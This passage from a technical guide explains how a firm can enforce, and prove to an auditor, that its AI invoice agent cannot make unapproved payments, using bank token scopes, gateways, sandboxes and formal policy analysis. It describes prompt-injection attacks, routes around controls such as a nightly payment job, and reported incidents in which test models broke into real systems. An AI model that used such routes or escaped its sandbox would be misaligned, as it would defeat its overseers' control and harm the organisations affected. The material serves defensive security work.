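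Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows the danger of assuming isolation. Anthropic and an outside partner were testing models' security skills in environments that should have had no internet access, and the prompt told the models that there was none. Because of a misunderstanding between the two organisations, the connection was open. In six runs, models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor its partner knew the connection was open until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July.

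The sentence in the prompt described a restriction that did not exist. That sentence may have made things worse, because the models mistook the real systems they found for parts of the exercise. Roughly one run in 23,500 led to a break-in, so anyone who had checked a few hundred of the other runs might have concluded that the isolation worked. Anthropic lists validating every path to the internet beforehand among the measures that would have helped. The invoice firm should likewise test forbidden connections from inside the sandbox, because its configuration file records only what the firm intended.

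### Restrictions that the bank applies

Only the director can give a token the PAY scope, which the agent's token lacks. This restriction holds unless the agent obtains his login, finds an existing PAY token or works through a program that has one, such as the nightly payment job. The bank's history shows when somebody created a token, but not when somebody copied an existing one onto the rented machine, so only part of the evidence is in a record the firm cannot alter.

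An approval rule at the bank is stronger if it applies to payments under every token, because the bank would then hold a payment until a person released it, even if the agent had found a PAY token. The auditor still has to ask which kinds of debit the rule covers, since a rule about transfers may not apply to card payments. If the firm's debit card number appears in an old email in the shared mailbox, the agent might be able to enter it on a supplier's website.

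For the invoice agent with its added command tool, the answers are as follows:

| Restriction | Who can change it | What decides | Route that avoids it | Record outside the firm's reach | Result for unapproved payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: "Never make a payment that a person has not approved" | The firm's developers | The model | Any payment that the model requests anyway | None | Setting |
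| Instruction file with the same rule | The developers, and the agent if it can write to the file | The model | The same | None | Setting |
| Permission list: no commands that contact the bank | The developers, users who save approvals, and the agent if it can write to the file | The harness | The same program in another form, or a script | None for files on the firm's machine | Setting |
| Classifier that reviews each call | Whoever controls the harness | A second model | Any call that it misjudges | None, unless its provider keeps one | Setting |
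| Sandbox: no access to stored credentials, and connections only to listed servers | Administrators of the rented machine and the cloud provider | The operating system | The permitted connection to the bank | None, unless the cloud provider keeps one | Enforced for the credentials, not for payments |
| No PAY scope on the agent's token | The director | The bank | Another PAY token, or a program that holds one | The bank's history of tokens, but not of copies | Enforced if no other PAY token is within reach |
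| Approval rule at the bank | The director | The bank | Kinds of debit that the rule does not cover | The bank's history of approval rules, if it keeps one | Enforced for the debits it covers |

The firm's argument should rest on the two restrictions at the bank, with the sandbox in support. The settings are still useful because they reduce the number of bad requests that reach the bank, but the argument should work without them. The firm could also make its task easier by removing the command tool and having an ordinary program unpack the zip files before the agent starts.

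### The objection that enforcement is configuration too

A sceptic could object that everything the table compares is a setting. The bank's approval rule is an option on a web page, the token's scope is an entry in a database, and the sandbox's rules are lines in a file. People chose all of these and can change them. If the permission list counts as a setting because the developers can edit it, the approval rule should count as one too, because the director can switch it off.

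Every enforced restriction is configuration somewhere. An approval rule differs from a line in the prompt in who can write it, where it acts and what trace a change leaves, and these are differences of degree. The system that Zheng and colleagues built illustrates this because it uses one language for all its rules. A privileged process loads some rules before the agent starts, and the agent cannot weaken them. The agent may add its own rules later. The same line of text can be in either group, but Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for the rules loaded before the agent starts. The agent's own rules help it to comply, but an attacker who controls the agent can weaken them.

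The auditor also needs to know whom a restriction binds. The approval rule binds the agent but not the director, who could switch it off for an hour on 12 June and let a payment through. Although the firm's claim covers only the agent, it would be false for that hour if the agent could have made a payment. To rule this out, the auditor needs the bank's dated history of the rule.

Whether a rule restricts the agent is a yes-or-no question, even though rules differ in degree. If any chain of steps led from the agent to the rule at any time in June, the rule did not restrict the agent then. Rules differ in how much has to go right to prevent such a chain. The line in the prompt depends on the model behaving well in every run. The approval rule depends on the bank's software working and on the director leaving the rule on and keeping his login away from the agent. The firm can make the approval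 rule depend on less by requiring a second person's consent for changes to it, if its bank offers this, and by moving the director's password-reset emails out of the shared mailbox before 1 June.

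## Enforcing the exclusion outside the agent

Without the PAY scope, the agent's token cannot start any payment, while the approval rule makes the bank check each payment separately. Restrictions outside an agent generally take one of these two forms. An organisation can withhold the means of causing the effect, such as a credential, a network route or the right to change a file, or it can send every relevant action through a gateway, a component outside the agent that checks each request and can refuse it.

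### Withholding the means

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, built a heavily restricted environment to find out how well coding agents work in one. Their strictest level shows what withholding involves in practice:

- **Network.** Every connection has to go through a proxy, a program that forwards traffic, and the proxy refuses any internet domain outside a list of 205. A firewall rejects connections that try to skip the proxy. It also blocks the address where programs on a cloud machine can often obtain the machine's own credentials.
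- **Files.** The agent can write to its working folders and a few others. The system's own folders are read-only.
- **Privileges.** The agent runs under an ordinary user account and has no way to become the administrator, who controls the proxy and the firewall.

Every program that the agent starts inherits these restrictions, so a script can do no more than the agent itself. The file restrictions prevent the agent from changing files but not from reading them. On the invoice firm's machine, the agent could still get a PAY token from a readable file, so the firm has to take the token off the machine or hide the file.

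The proxy uses default denial, refusing access to any site that nobody has explicitly permitted. The invoice agent's machine needs only four sites: the mailbox, the accounting system, the bank and the model's vendor. An auditor can check this list entry by entry, whereas a list of forbidden sites would require the firm to think of every site through which money could leave.

Even when the list of permitted destinations is short, an auditor has to check what the agent could obtain or do through each one. The standard solutions to the test tasks used 21 domains that were not on the list, but blocking them made only one task impossible, because a permitted site offered an equivalent file in every other case.

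The packaging supplier's invoice for 4,200 euros passes through such an environment as follows:

1. The model requests a draft payment, and the harness runs the tool.
2. The operating system allows the connection because the bank is on the list.
3. The bank finds the WRITE scope on the token and stores the draft.
4. The finance manager releases the draft on her phone, which the agent cannot reach.

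Suppose a forged invoice contains hidden text that gets the model to write a script to pay the forger. The script sends the bank a payment request with the agent's token, and the bank refuses it because the token has no PAY scope. The script searches the machine for another token and finds none. It then tries to enter the firm's debit card number on a shopping site, but the firewall rejects the connection. Neither refusal depended on anyone recognising the forgery or on how the model behaved.

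### Checking each action at a gateway

*Agent Safety is a Box* describes a gateway for agents that run in the cloud. Brooker, who wrote it, is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells the components in his example. The agent runs in an isolated environment that can send data only to the gateway. The gateway provides the agent's tools and applies rules to each tool call.

Brooker's sample rule lets a program logged in as "refund-agent" use the refund tool if the amount is below 500. It is written in Cedar, a policy language that denies any request no rule permits. The rule checks the caller, the action and one argument, but not what has happened so far, so an agent could issue ten refunds of 499 for the same order. Brooker also mentions a stricter policy that allows each order one refund, for no more than the purchase price. To apply it, the gateway has to look up the order.

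The invoice firm could put a gateway of its own between the agent and the bank. The gateway would run on a separate machine and hold the bank token, so the agent would have no bank credential at all. The request for 4,200 euros would then go through these steps:

1. **Identity.** The gateway establishes which program is calling from the credential that came with the connection. It ignores anything the model writes about who it is.
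2. **Action.** "Create a draft" is on the list of permitted actions. "Start a payment" and "create a token" are not.
3. **Arguments.** The gateway checks the amount and compares the account number with a list of suppliers that only a person can edit.
4. **Current state.** It checks that nobody has already drafted or paid this invoice.
5. **Effect.** It attaches the token and sends the bank exactly the request that it checked.

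If a forger writes in the supplier's name to announce a new bank account, the agent may accept the change and request a draft to that account. The caller, the action and the amount are acceptable, but the account number does not match the list. The gateway rejects the request and returns the reason to the agent, and the bank never receives the request. In the first arrangement, the bank would have stored this draft, and the finance manager might have released it.

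The firm's claim about June can hold without this check, because a payment that the finance manager releases to the wrong account still counts as approved. The claim depends on the bank's approval rule, a gateway further along the route. At that gateway, the caller is the finance manager, the action is the release, the arguments are the amount and account number, and the state is whether the draft has changed since she saw it.

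### Short-lived and narrow tokens

The agent's original token lets it draft any payment to anyone throughout June. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) argues against giving agents standing permissions like this. In its design, the agent submits a proposal, and the system turns it into a structured record of the action, the circumstances and the applicable policy. Several independent evaluators assess the record. These may be programs that check rules or current data, or a person for riskier actions. If they approve, the system issues a temporary identity that is valid for one action on one resource within a set time. If the agent proposes shutting down a cloud server, for example, the identity would cover only that server, and the system might have to check again that the server carries no traffic.

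A token that expires after ten minutes limits what a thief can do with a copy. If the firm finds a copy in an old log file, it knows that the copy was useful for ten minutes at most. The expiry does much less to restrict the agent, which can ask for another token. The token's narrow scope restricts the agent, as long as the issuer refuses to grant a wider one.

The issuer therefore becomes part of the trusted base. He and Yu say their design assumes nobody has compromised the underlying system, the evaluators or the component that issues identities. Some issuers also require proof of which software is running before they release a key. If the bank offers only long-lived tokens, the firm's gateway can keep the bank's token and give the agent short-lived ones that work only at the gateway.

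### The gap between check and effect

A gateway can apply the right rule to the right request and still let a bad payment through. Suppose at 9:00 the finance manager opens a draft payment of 4,200 euros to the packaging supplier. At 9:01 the agent, while working on another email, changes the supplier's account number in the bank's list of payees. At 9:02 she presses "release". If the bank looks up the account number only when it makes the payment, the money goes to an account she never saw. The worksheet requires a person to have released that amount to that account number, so the firm's claim would be false.

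Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, proves that this danger exists whenever the check and the effect are separate steps and something outside the system's control can happen between them. Let *a* be an action and *s* the state of the world when the gateway checks it. The argument has three steps:

1. The gateway finds that *a* is admissible in *s* and records "allow".
2. An outside event changes *s* into *s\**, in which *a* is no longer admissible.
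3. The system carries out *a* in *s\** because the recorded decision is still "allow".

The only complete remedy is to make the check and the effect one atomic step, so that nothing else can happen between them. A database can do this by locking the relevant records until both are finished. Better rules do not help, because the rule gave the correct answer for *s*. A second check just before the effect does not help either, because an event can still occur between that check and the effect. Asking a person also leaves a gap. In the finance manager's case, her decision is another check, and the payment comes after it.

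The proof's conclusion is partly built into its definitions, because Fernandez counts any mechanism that closes the gap as an atomic step. The proof also doesn't apply where nothing relevant can change between the check and the action. Brooker's limit of 500, for instance, applies to an amount in the request itself, which cannot change if the gateway forwards the same request. Fernandez classifies several widely used authorisation systems, including Cedar, as having the gap, and his own protocol as atomic. The auditor can make better use of the proof by asking which events could change the answer between the check and the payment.

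*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an "execution-boundary profile", which specifies how a component that carries out high-risk actions could close the gap. In the paper's example, a company transfers USDC, a digital currency, from its treasury, and the original request allows up to 10,000 units to a named recipient.

1. The agent proposes one complete payment of 7,500 units to that recipient, with a fee of at most 25. It may not leave any detail open for later. The system computes a fingerprint of the proposal, a short code that changes if any detail does.
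2. A checker compares the proposal with the original request and with two policies. The basic policy sets a limit of 10,000. The day-to-day policy sets a limit of 9,000 and may tighten the basic policy but never loosen it.
3. The checker also asks for evidence that the recipient is on the approved list, that the account holds enough money and that enough people have approved the payment. It records its decision with a derivation that others can check.
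4. If everything is in order, a separate step issues a grant for this payment alone.
5. When someone presents the grant, the paying component repeats the checks, marks the grant as used and makes the payment, all in one atomic step.

If the agent changes the recipient after step 4, the fingerprint no longer matches and the component refuses. It also refuses if the approval has expired or someone has revoked the grant. If 32 requests arrive at once with the same grant, the first to get through uses up the grant and the other 31 fail.

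Wu and colleagues tested that last case 100 times with a small program, and exactly one request succeeded each time. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another tried to revoke it, and no payment followed a revocation. The "payment" was a test effect inside the program, protected by a lock, so these results show that the design can be built, but not that a bank's systems behave this way. Wu and colleagues all work for a security company, and they state that the profile does not establish that every route to a payment requires a grant.

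The invoice firm cannot make its own check and the bank's payment atomic, because the payment happens on another company's computers, so the bank has to close the gap between them. The bank could store the account number in the draft when the agent creates it, or, as part of the payment, compare the number the finance manager saw with the number it is about to pay. The firm should ask in May what happens to an existing draft when someone changes the payee. If the draft changes too, the firm can take away the agent's right to edit payees at the bank, so that the agent cannot change the payee between the check and the payment.

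### When the gateway fails

A gateway may crash, lose its connection to the supplier list or receive an answer it cannot interpret. In these cases it should refuse the request, which engineers call failing closed. The profile by Wu and colleagues distinguishes valid evidence from unknown, missing, expired or contradictory evidence, and only valid evidence counts towards permission. The gateway therefore refuses a request if the service that stores approvals times out.

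The network also has to fail closed. If the machine connects directly to the internet when the proxy stops, the restriction disappears without anyone changing a rule. Davidovich and colleagues use the firewall to reject direct connections, so an agent whose proxy has stopped should have no network access. Before each agent starts, they also run probes that attempt forbidden operations, look for ways around the restrictions, and confirm that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, they discard the environment and build a new one.

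A lost reply is harder to deal with. If the connection drops before the bank answers the gateway's request, the bank may or may not have acted on it. Repeating the request may leave the firm with two drafts, or two payments if it was a payment request. A single-use grant prevents this if the bank itself records that the grant has been used. Otherwise, somebody should check the bank's records before the gateway tries again.

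Because the gateway fails closed, invoices wait while it is down, and somebody may want to give the agent the bank token directly until it works again. That would create a new route around the gateway, which the auditor would have to consider for as long as it existed. The finance manager can instead pay urgent invoices herself in the bank's app.

### Which way is easier to demonstrate

To demonstrate that it has withheld a credential from the agent, the firm shows which credentials the agent can reach and what each one permits. No one has to interpret a rule about amounts or payees. No approval can go out of date either, because the bank never approves a payment for a token without the PAY scope. The main weakness is still the firm's own inventory of the agent's credentials.

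The agent must have no way around a gateway, so a gateway needs the same inventory. Brooker's gateway works only because the environment blocks every other destination. The firm must also show that the rules block every bad request, that the gateway forwards exactly what it checked, that the data it uses are correct, and that nothing relevant can change between the check and the action taking effect. A mathematical proof may cover the rules, and the gateway's log may help with the rest, but the auditor must then examine the proof and the log too.

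In return, a gateway lets the agent do more. If the firm withholds every means of paying, a person has to approve even the monthly electricity bill. A gateway could let the agent pay regular suppliers up to a daily total of 500 euros and hold everything else for approval. The firm could no longer claim that the agent cannot move money without approval, but it could make the checkable claim that the agent cannot move more than 500 euros a day without it.

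The choice therefore depends on whether the agent ever needs to cause the effect. The invoice agent does not need to move money by itself, so the firm should withhold the PAY scope and keep the bank's approval rule as a second barrier.

### The confused deputy

Whichever way the firm chooses, the agent still has to use some services, and these may have powers that the agent lacks. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this went wrong at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to files there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler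 overwrote the records.

The compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence to write in its own directory. It could not specify to the operating system which authority to apply to a given file. Hardy considered making the compiler check the file names that customers supplied, but it was hard to decide which names to reject. Some people had good reasons to send output to the compiler's directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive file there. Tymshare added a command that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

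Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and carry the right to use it. A customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no capability for the billing file could not direct output there. The single-use grant in Wu and colleagues' profile similarly identifies one payment and permits only that payment. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks.

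The firm's own gateway could become a confused deputy. Suppose the director also uses it to pay salaries, and it holds one token with the PAY scope for both callers. A mistake in the gateway's rules could then let the agent make a payment with the director's authority. The gateway should hold a separate token for each caller and use only that token for the caller's requests. If a rule then mistakenly lets through a payment request from the agent, the bank still refuses it because the agent's token lacks the PAY scope.

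Brooker acknowledges that a gateway is safe only if an agent cannot use the tools behind it in unexpected ways. He thinks that the designers of cloud services have already done much of the work needed to prevent this, because they assume that clients may be malicious. That is less likely to be true of a service that a company set up for its own staff.

OpenAI (2026) reports that in July 2026, models it was testing reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test environment allowed network access only for installing software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the package service had its own internet access and acted on the models' requests. It also reports new controls meant to ensure that compromising one service is not enough to reach the internet.

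Every service that an agent can reach therefore joins the trusted base, along with the powers that the service holds. For the invoice agent, the firm can list them:

| Service within reach | Power that the agent lacks | What has to be true in June |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Receives password-reset links, if the bank sends them there | The director's links go to another address |
| Accounting system | Its nightly job can pay invoices | The job is off, and the bank has cancelled its PAY token |
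| The firm's gateway | Holds the bank token | The agent's requests use a token without the PAY scope |
| The model's vendor | Can run code and web searches on its own servers | The vendor holds none of the firm's bank credentials |
| The bank | Can move the money | It pays only after a person's release |

The firm can show the auditor evidence for the first three rows. It can also show that it never gave the vendor a credential, but it has to make sure no token appears in the text it sends to the model. For the bank, it still relies on trust.

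### What restriction costs

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much their restrictions reduced the usefulness of coding agents. The researchers all work for Accomplish AI, which paid for the study. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction. The agent had administrator rights and an open network at the first level, and an ordinary user account at the second. The third level was the strict environment with the proxy and the read-only folders.

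Hardening, as they call such restrictions, did not lower performance uniformly. Every combination solved fewer tasks and cost more per task at the strict level than at the open one, but the amounts varied a great deal:

| Model and harness | Change in success rate (percentage points) | Change in cost per task (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | −7.1 | +167.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | −18.0 | +16.0 |
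| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | −18.3 | +21.4 |

Small differences between models mean little here, because each task was attempted three times and these figures have no error margins. But a firm that chose its model based on results from an unrestricted environment might well choose the wrong one.

Seven of the tasks were impossible at the strict level because they required something it forbids. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent. Of this 7.4-point loss, 5.6 points had already appeared at the second level, with the ordinary user account. The proxy, the read-only folders and the other additions accounted for the rest.

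The loss was also concentrated in the 32 of 82 tasks for which the benchmark's standard solution no longer worked under the restrictions. Success on these fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent. On the other 50, it fell from 73.8 to 71.8 per cent, a difference that may be due to chance.

The agents rarely gave up when something blocked them. The share of runs that ended early barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0 to 16.4 per cent. To find the source of the extra cost, one model was run 100 times on each of two tasks at the strict level, and all 200 records were read. The median cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling tools from source code when it could not install them in the usual way. Across all the models, runs that hit the network restrictions averaged 10.5 refusals.

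An agent that is refused an action may try other routes even if nobody is attacking it, so it may use one the firm forgot to block. The study did not test whether the restrictions would stop an attacker.

It also did not test gateways, but it cites earlier work on systems that check an agent's actions against a policy. One of them, CaMeL, used 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors charge for) and completed fewer tasks. Another, Progent, largely kept its agents' usefulness. The effect on token use and usefulness seems to depend heavily on the system's design and the agent's tasks.

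The invoice agent would probably lose less than the coding agents did, because it doesn't need to install software or explore the internet. The firm can estimate the loss in advance by checking whether the usual way of doing each task would still work, a check that predicted the loss in the study. It can go through the invoices from May, note which tools, files and sites the agent used for each, and see which steps the restrictions would block. If the agent may no longer edit payees at the bank, for example, the finance manager will have to enter every new supplier there herself.

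## Proving that the rules never permit the action

If the firm puts its own gateway between the agent and the bank, the auditor will want to know whether the gateway's rules could ever let the agent release a payment. The gateway might refuse a thousand test requests and still permit the next one. If the rules are written in a language with an exact meaning, a program can analyze them to determine whether they permit any possible request by the agent to release a payment.

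### From rules to a formula

Cedar, the policy language used in Brooker's sample rule, supports this kind of analysis. A Cedar request specifies who is asking, which action they want, what it acts on, and the context, such as an amount. Each rule either permits or forbids requests. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does.

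Suppose that in May the firm's gateway has three permit rules:

1. The invoice agent may create a draft of up to 5,000 euros.
2. The director may release any payment.
3. Any program in the group "accounting" may release a payment below 50 euros.

Someone wrote rule 3 for the nightly job, which releases small drafts to save the finance manager the trouble.

To analyse the rules, one treats the request *r* as an unknown. Each rule becomes a condition on *r*, and together they give a formula:

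allowed(*r*) = rule1(*r*) or rule2(*r*) or rule3(*r*)

The excluded action adds two more conditions, that the agent sent *r* and that *r* is a request to release a payment. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles numbers and text as well as plain logic, then searches for values that meet all the conditions at once. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such request exists. This result covers every amount because the solver reasons about the conditions instead of trying amounts one by one. For example, it can determine that a rule allowing orders of "at least 100 or fewer than 100" items allows every order.

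Rule 1 covers a different action and rule 2 covers a different person, but rule 3 may apply, so the formula can be satisfied here. The solver returns a counterexample, a specific request that the rules would allow, such as the agent releasing 49 euros as a member of "accounting".

Nobody has put the agent in that group. But Cedar's analysis searches through all possible data about users and groups as well as all possible requests, so it also covers the case in which someone adds the agent to the group on 12 June. The firm therefore adds a forbid rule:

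4. The invoice agent may not release any payment.

The formula now requires *r* to be a release request from the agent and also not to be one, so it is unsatisfiable. A person can see this with four rules, but probably not with several hundred that different people wrote over the years.

*Cedar* (2024) reports that the translation into formulas is sound, complete and decidable: the solver misses no permitted request, its counterexamples are real, and a program can always compute an answer. Cedar achieves this by limiting what rules can express, for example by excluding loops. Computing an answer may still take a long time. *CloudSec* (2023), which applies the same method to other kinds of policy, found that the performance of two widely used solvers could drop sharply.

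Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error when the gateway evaluates it. If a forbid rule reads a missing field, for example, Cedar would ignore it, and a permit rule might then let the request through. Cedar's validator catches many such errors by checking the rules against a description of the tools and their inputs, so the firm should run it before the analysis.

### How Amazon uses the method

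Amazon Web Services (AWS) used solvers on access rules before agents became common. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) describes AWS's internal service Zelkova, which analyses the rules that govern customers' cloud accounts. Zelkova turns two policies into formulas and determines whether one permits anything that the other doesn't. Such a comparison can also prove that a policy never permits a particular action. One writes a reference policy that permits everything except that action, then checks that the real policy permits nothing more. *AutoCedar* (2026) notes that many requirements for Cedar policies can take this form.

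If the invoice firm rents its machine from AWS and keeps the nightly job's PAY token in AWS storage, this kind of analysis could show that the account's rules never let the agent's machine read the token.

AWS sells AgentCore, a set of services for agents that includes a gateway for tool calls. It made Cedar policies for that gateway generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a solver checks the rules when someone writes them and when they are attached to a gateway. The solver finds rules that can never apply, such as one for customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum", and forbid rules that completely cancel a permit rule.

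These automatic checks look for mistakes that any policy might contain, so the firm has to check separately whether its agent can release a payment. AWS provides an open-source tool for such analysis, which can also compare two versions of a policy. In its example, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An administrator then adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders above 200. The new rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule would have blocked, even though the added condition makes it look stricter. If the invoice firm changes its rules during June, the same comparison would show whether the change lets the agent do anything new.

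AgentCore can also use a language model to draft the rules from an English description. A draft may be free of contradictions and still differ from what the administrator meant. *AutoCedar* addresses this by deriving the target from material that people have reviewed and setting it before the model writes any rules, so the solver can check the draft against an independent standard.

A favourable result from the solver is not evidence that the gateway enforces the rules. According to AWS, an administrator can set a policy to "LOG_ONLY", which records each decision without enforcing it, and the analysis would give the same result. The firm also needs evidence that the rules it analysed were the ones running.

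### A path through permitted steps

The solver has shown that the agent may never call "release payment". In May, the agent can still cause money to leave the account. Every night the job finds drafts below 50 euros and sends the gateway a request to release them. The gateway attaches the job's own PAY token, and the bank's approval rule still exempts payments of that size. The agent can therefore create a draft for 40 euros and wait for the job to have it released. With 105 such drafts, it could pay the packaging supplier's entire invoice for 4,200 euros.

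The analysis missed this because it asked only about requests from the agent. To ask about the effect, the firm has to draw a graph of every service involved and record the condition for each step from one to the next:

| Step | Condition | Where the firm finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent creates a draft through the gateway | At most 5,000 euros | Rule 1 |
| The bank stores the draft | None | The bank's documentation |
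| The nightly job asks to release the draft | Below 50 euros | The job's code |
| The gateway passes the request on | Below 50 euros, from a program in "accounting" | Rule 3 |
| The bank pays without a person's release | Below 50 euros | The bank's approval rule |

The search starts with everything the agent can do directly. It adds whatever other programs may do in response, then what may follow from that, until it finds nothing new. If it finds a debit that no person has released, the solver checks whether a single payment can meet every condition on the path to that debit. A payment of 40 euros does, and the search reports the path from the agent through the draft, the job and the gateway to the bank.

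A graph of permissions alone would also have found this path, because rule 3 and the bank's approval rule both let the job release payments below 50 euros. But someone would have to read the job's code to find out whether it releases drafts that the agent created, because the graph would not show this. If the job released only drafts that the finance manager had created, the agent could not use the job to make payments, and the code would give the kind of tighter bound that Miller and Shapiro described.

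The firm will probably have to draw this graph itself. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a tool that analyses several types of AWS policy together. But the paper reports no known earlier work that verifies how information flows through cloud policies for connected devices, a problem similar to following a draft from one service to the next.

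Before 1 June, the firm switches off the job, has the bank cancel the job's token, deletes rule 3 and removes the bank's exemption for small payments. It then repeats the search and finds no path. The route through supplier records marked "pay automatically" is gone too, because it needed the job. This result is a proof only for the services in the graph, so the search would miss any other payment feature in the accounting system that nobody listed.

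### When no algorithm can decide

The graph above stays the same while the agent works, but in some systems programs can create new programs or accounts and pass rights to them, so the graph grows. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether one can always determine if a right could reach someone who should not have it.

Their model starts from a table of rights like the one Anderson's reference monitor uses. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command first checks that certain rights are present, then enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users, programs and files. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read the file. A right leaks if a command enters it in a cell that did not contain it before. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak.

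Anyone applying this definition first has to remove the people they trust from the table. The invoice firm's director can grant the right to pay whenever he likes, so if he were left in, the answer would always be "unsafe".

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm answers the question for every system of this kind. They did so by making the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. The imitation works like this:

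- Each cell of the tape becomes a program in the table, and each program owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the program holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the program at the machine's current position.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks for these rights and replaces them.
- When the machine moves past the end of the tape used so far, the command creates a new program.

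The right that stands for the final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could detect every possible leak could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

The question becomes decidable under certain restrictions. If each command makes only one change to the table, an algorithm exists, although Harrison and colleagues call such systems "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the original argument about how hard this case is to compute. If no command can create anything, the table has only finitely many possible contents and a program can in principle search them all, but the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the table. Some specific systems are much easier. According to the textbook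 chapter *Foundational Results*, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the system for one that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year as Harrison and colleagues' paper.

This is consistent with the claim that Cedar's analysis is decidable. The solver examines fixed rules, whereas Harrison and colleagues asked what a table can become as commands change it.

The invoice firm avoids the problem because its agent cannot create tokens, add users or grant rights. If the agent has the command tool, it can start new programs, but the worksheet counts every program on the rented machine as the agent, so they all share one node in the graph. A company whose agents start other agents and hand them credentials could not rely on a general algorithm to prove its system safe. As Harrison and colleagues point out, it might still be able to prove safety for its particular system.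 It might also forbid the agents to pass on certain rights.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

Even a perfect set of rules needs software to apply it, and an operating system that protects that software from the agent. The best-known proof about an operating system concerns seL4, a microkernel (an operating system's core reduced to the essentials). Its verified part has about 10,000 lines of code.

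seL4's developers list several results, each with a proof that a computer has checked. The C code does exactly what the specification describes. In some configurations, the machine code also does what the C code does, and the kernel prevents a program from changing another's data without authorisation, interfering with its access to resources or learning its information. If the invoice firm ran the agent and the gateway as separate programs on such a kernel, the agent could not alter the gateway's rules in memory, provided that nobody had given it write access. The proofs would not show that the rules were right.

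seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what the results depend on:

- the hardware works as the formal model describes
- about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct
- devices that can write to memory directly, without going through the processor, do not misbehave
- for secrecy, information leaks only through channels that the model includes, which leaves out timing

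The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. The developers have since removed this assumption for some processors by checking the compiler's output.

The kernel's developers report no functional defect in verified code since they completed the main proof in 2009, but have since found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out, including start-up code and code affected by assumptions about hardware and compilers. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, an older description of the same work, warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

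The invoice firm's rented machine almost certainly runs an ordinary operating system with no such proof. The gateway is on a separate machine, so its rules do not depend on that operating system.

### A proof with every call

Cedar's solver has to decide the question by itself, so the rules must stay simple enough for it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires the agent to supply a mathematical proof that each tool call keeps to an agreed contract. A small program checks the proof, and the call runs only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is routine, even when finding it is very hard. The idea comes from proof-carrying code (Necula, 1997), in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run.

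The main example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a trip for a family. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels with a rating of at least 7, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agent works inside an "Airlock", a sandbox that holds the passport and carries out the agent's calls. When an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the agent cannot prove that doing so complies with the contract, so the Airlock blocks the call without needing to recognise the email as an attack.

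For each tool, the contract includes a model of everything that may happen while the tool runs. Write *C(s)* for "all the contract's clauses hold in state *s*", and *D(i, s, s′)* for "if the tool starts in state *s* with input *i*, the model allows state *s′* during or after the call". For every state *s* that fits what the agent can see and in which *C(s)* holds, the agent must prove two things:

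1. There is at least one *s′* for which *D(i, s, s′)* holds.
2. For every *s′*, if *D(i, s, s′)* holds, then *C(s′)* holds.

Condition 2 requires that nothing the model allows can break the contract. Condition 1 is needed because a call that the model doesn't describe would otherwise meet condition 2 automatically.

The Airlock writes out the statement to be proved, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one. The proof must cover changes that the models allow while the agent prepares the proof and the checker reads it. If preparing and reading the proof takes longer than the agent's request specified, the call does not run. This is another way to deal with the gap between the check and the call's effect.

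At the invoice firm, one clause would be that no money has left the account without a person's release. The Airlock must keep the clauses true between calls as well. If the nightly job is still running and the models include it, a waiting draft for 40 euros would put that at risk. The firm could add a clause forbidding waiting drafts below 50 euros. The agent could then never prove that creating such a draft keeps to the contract.

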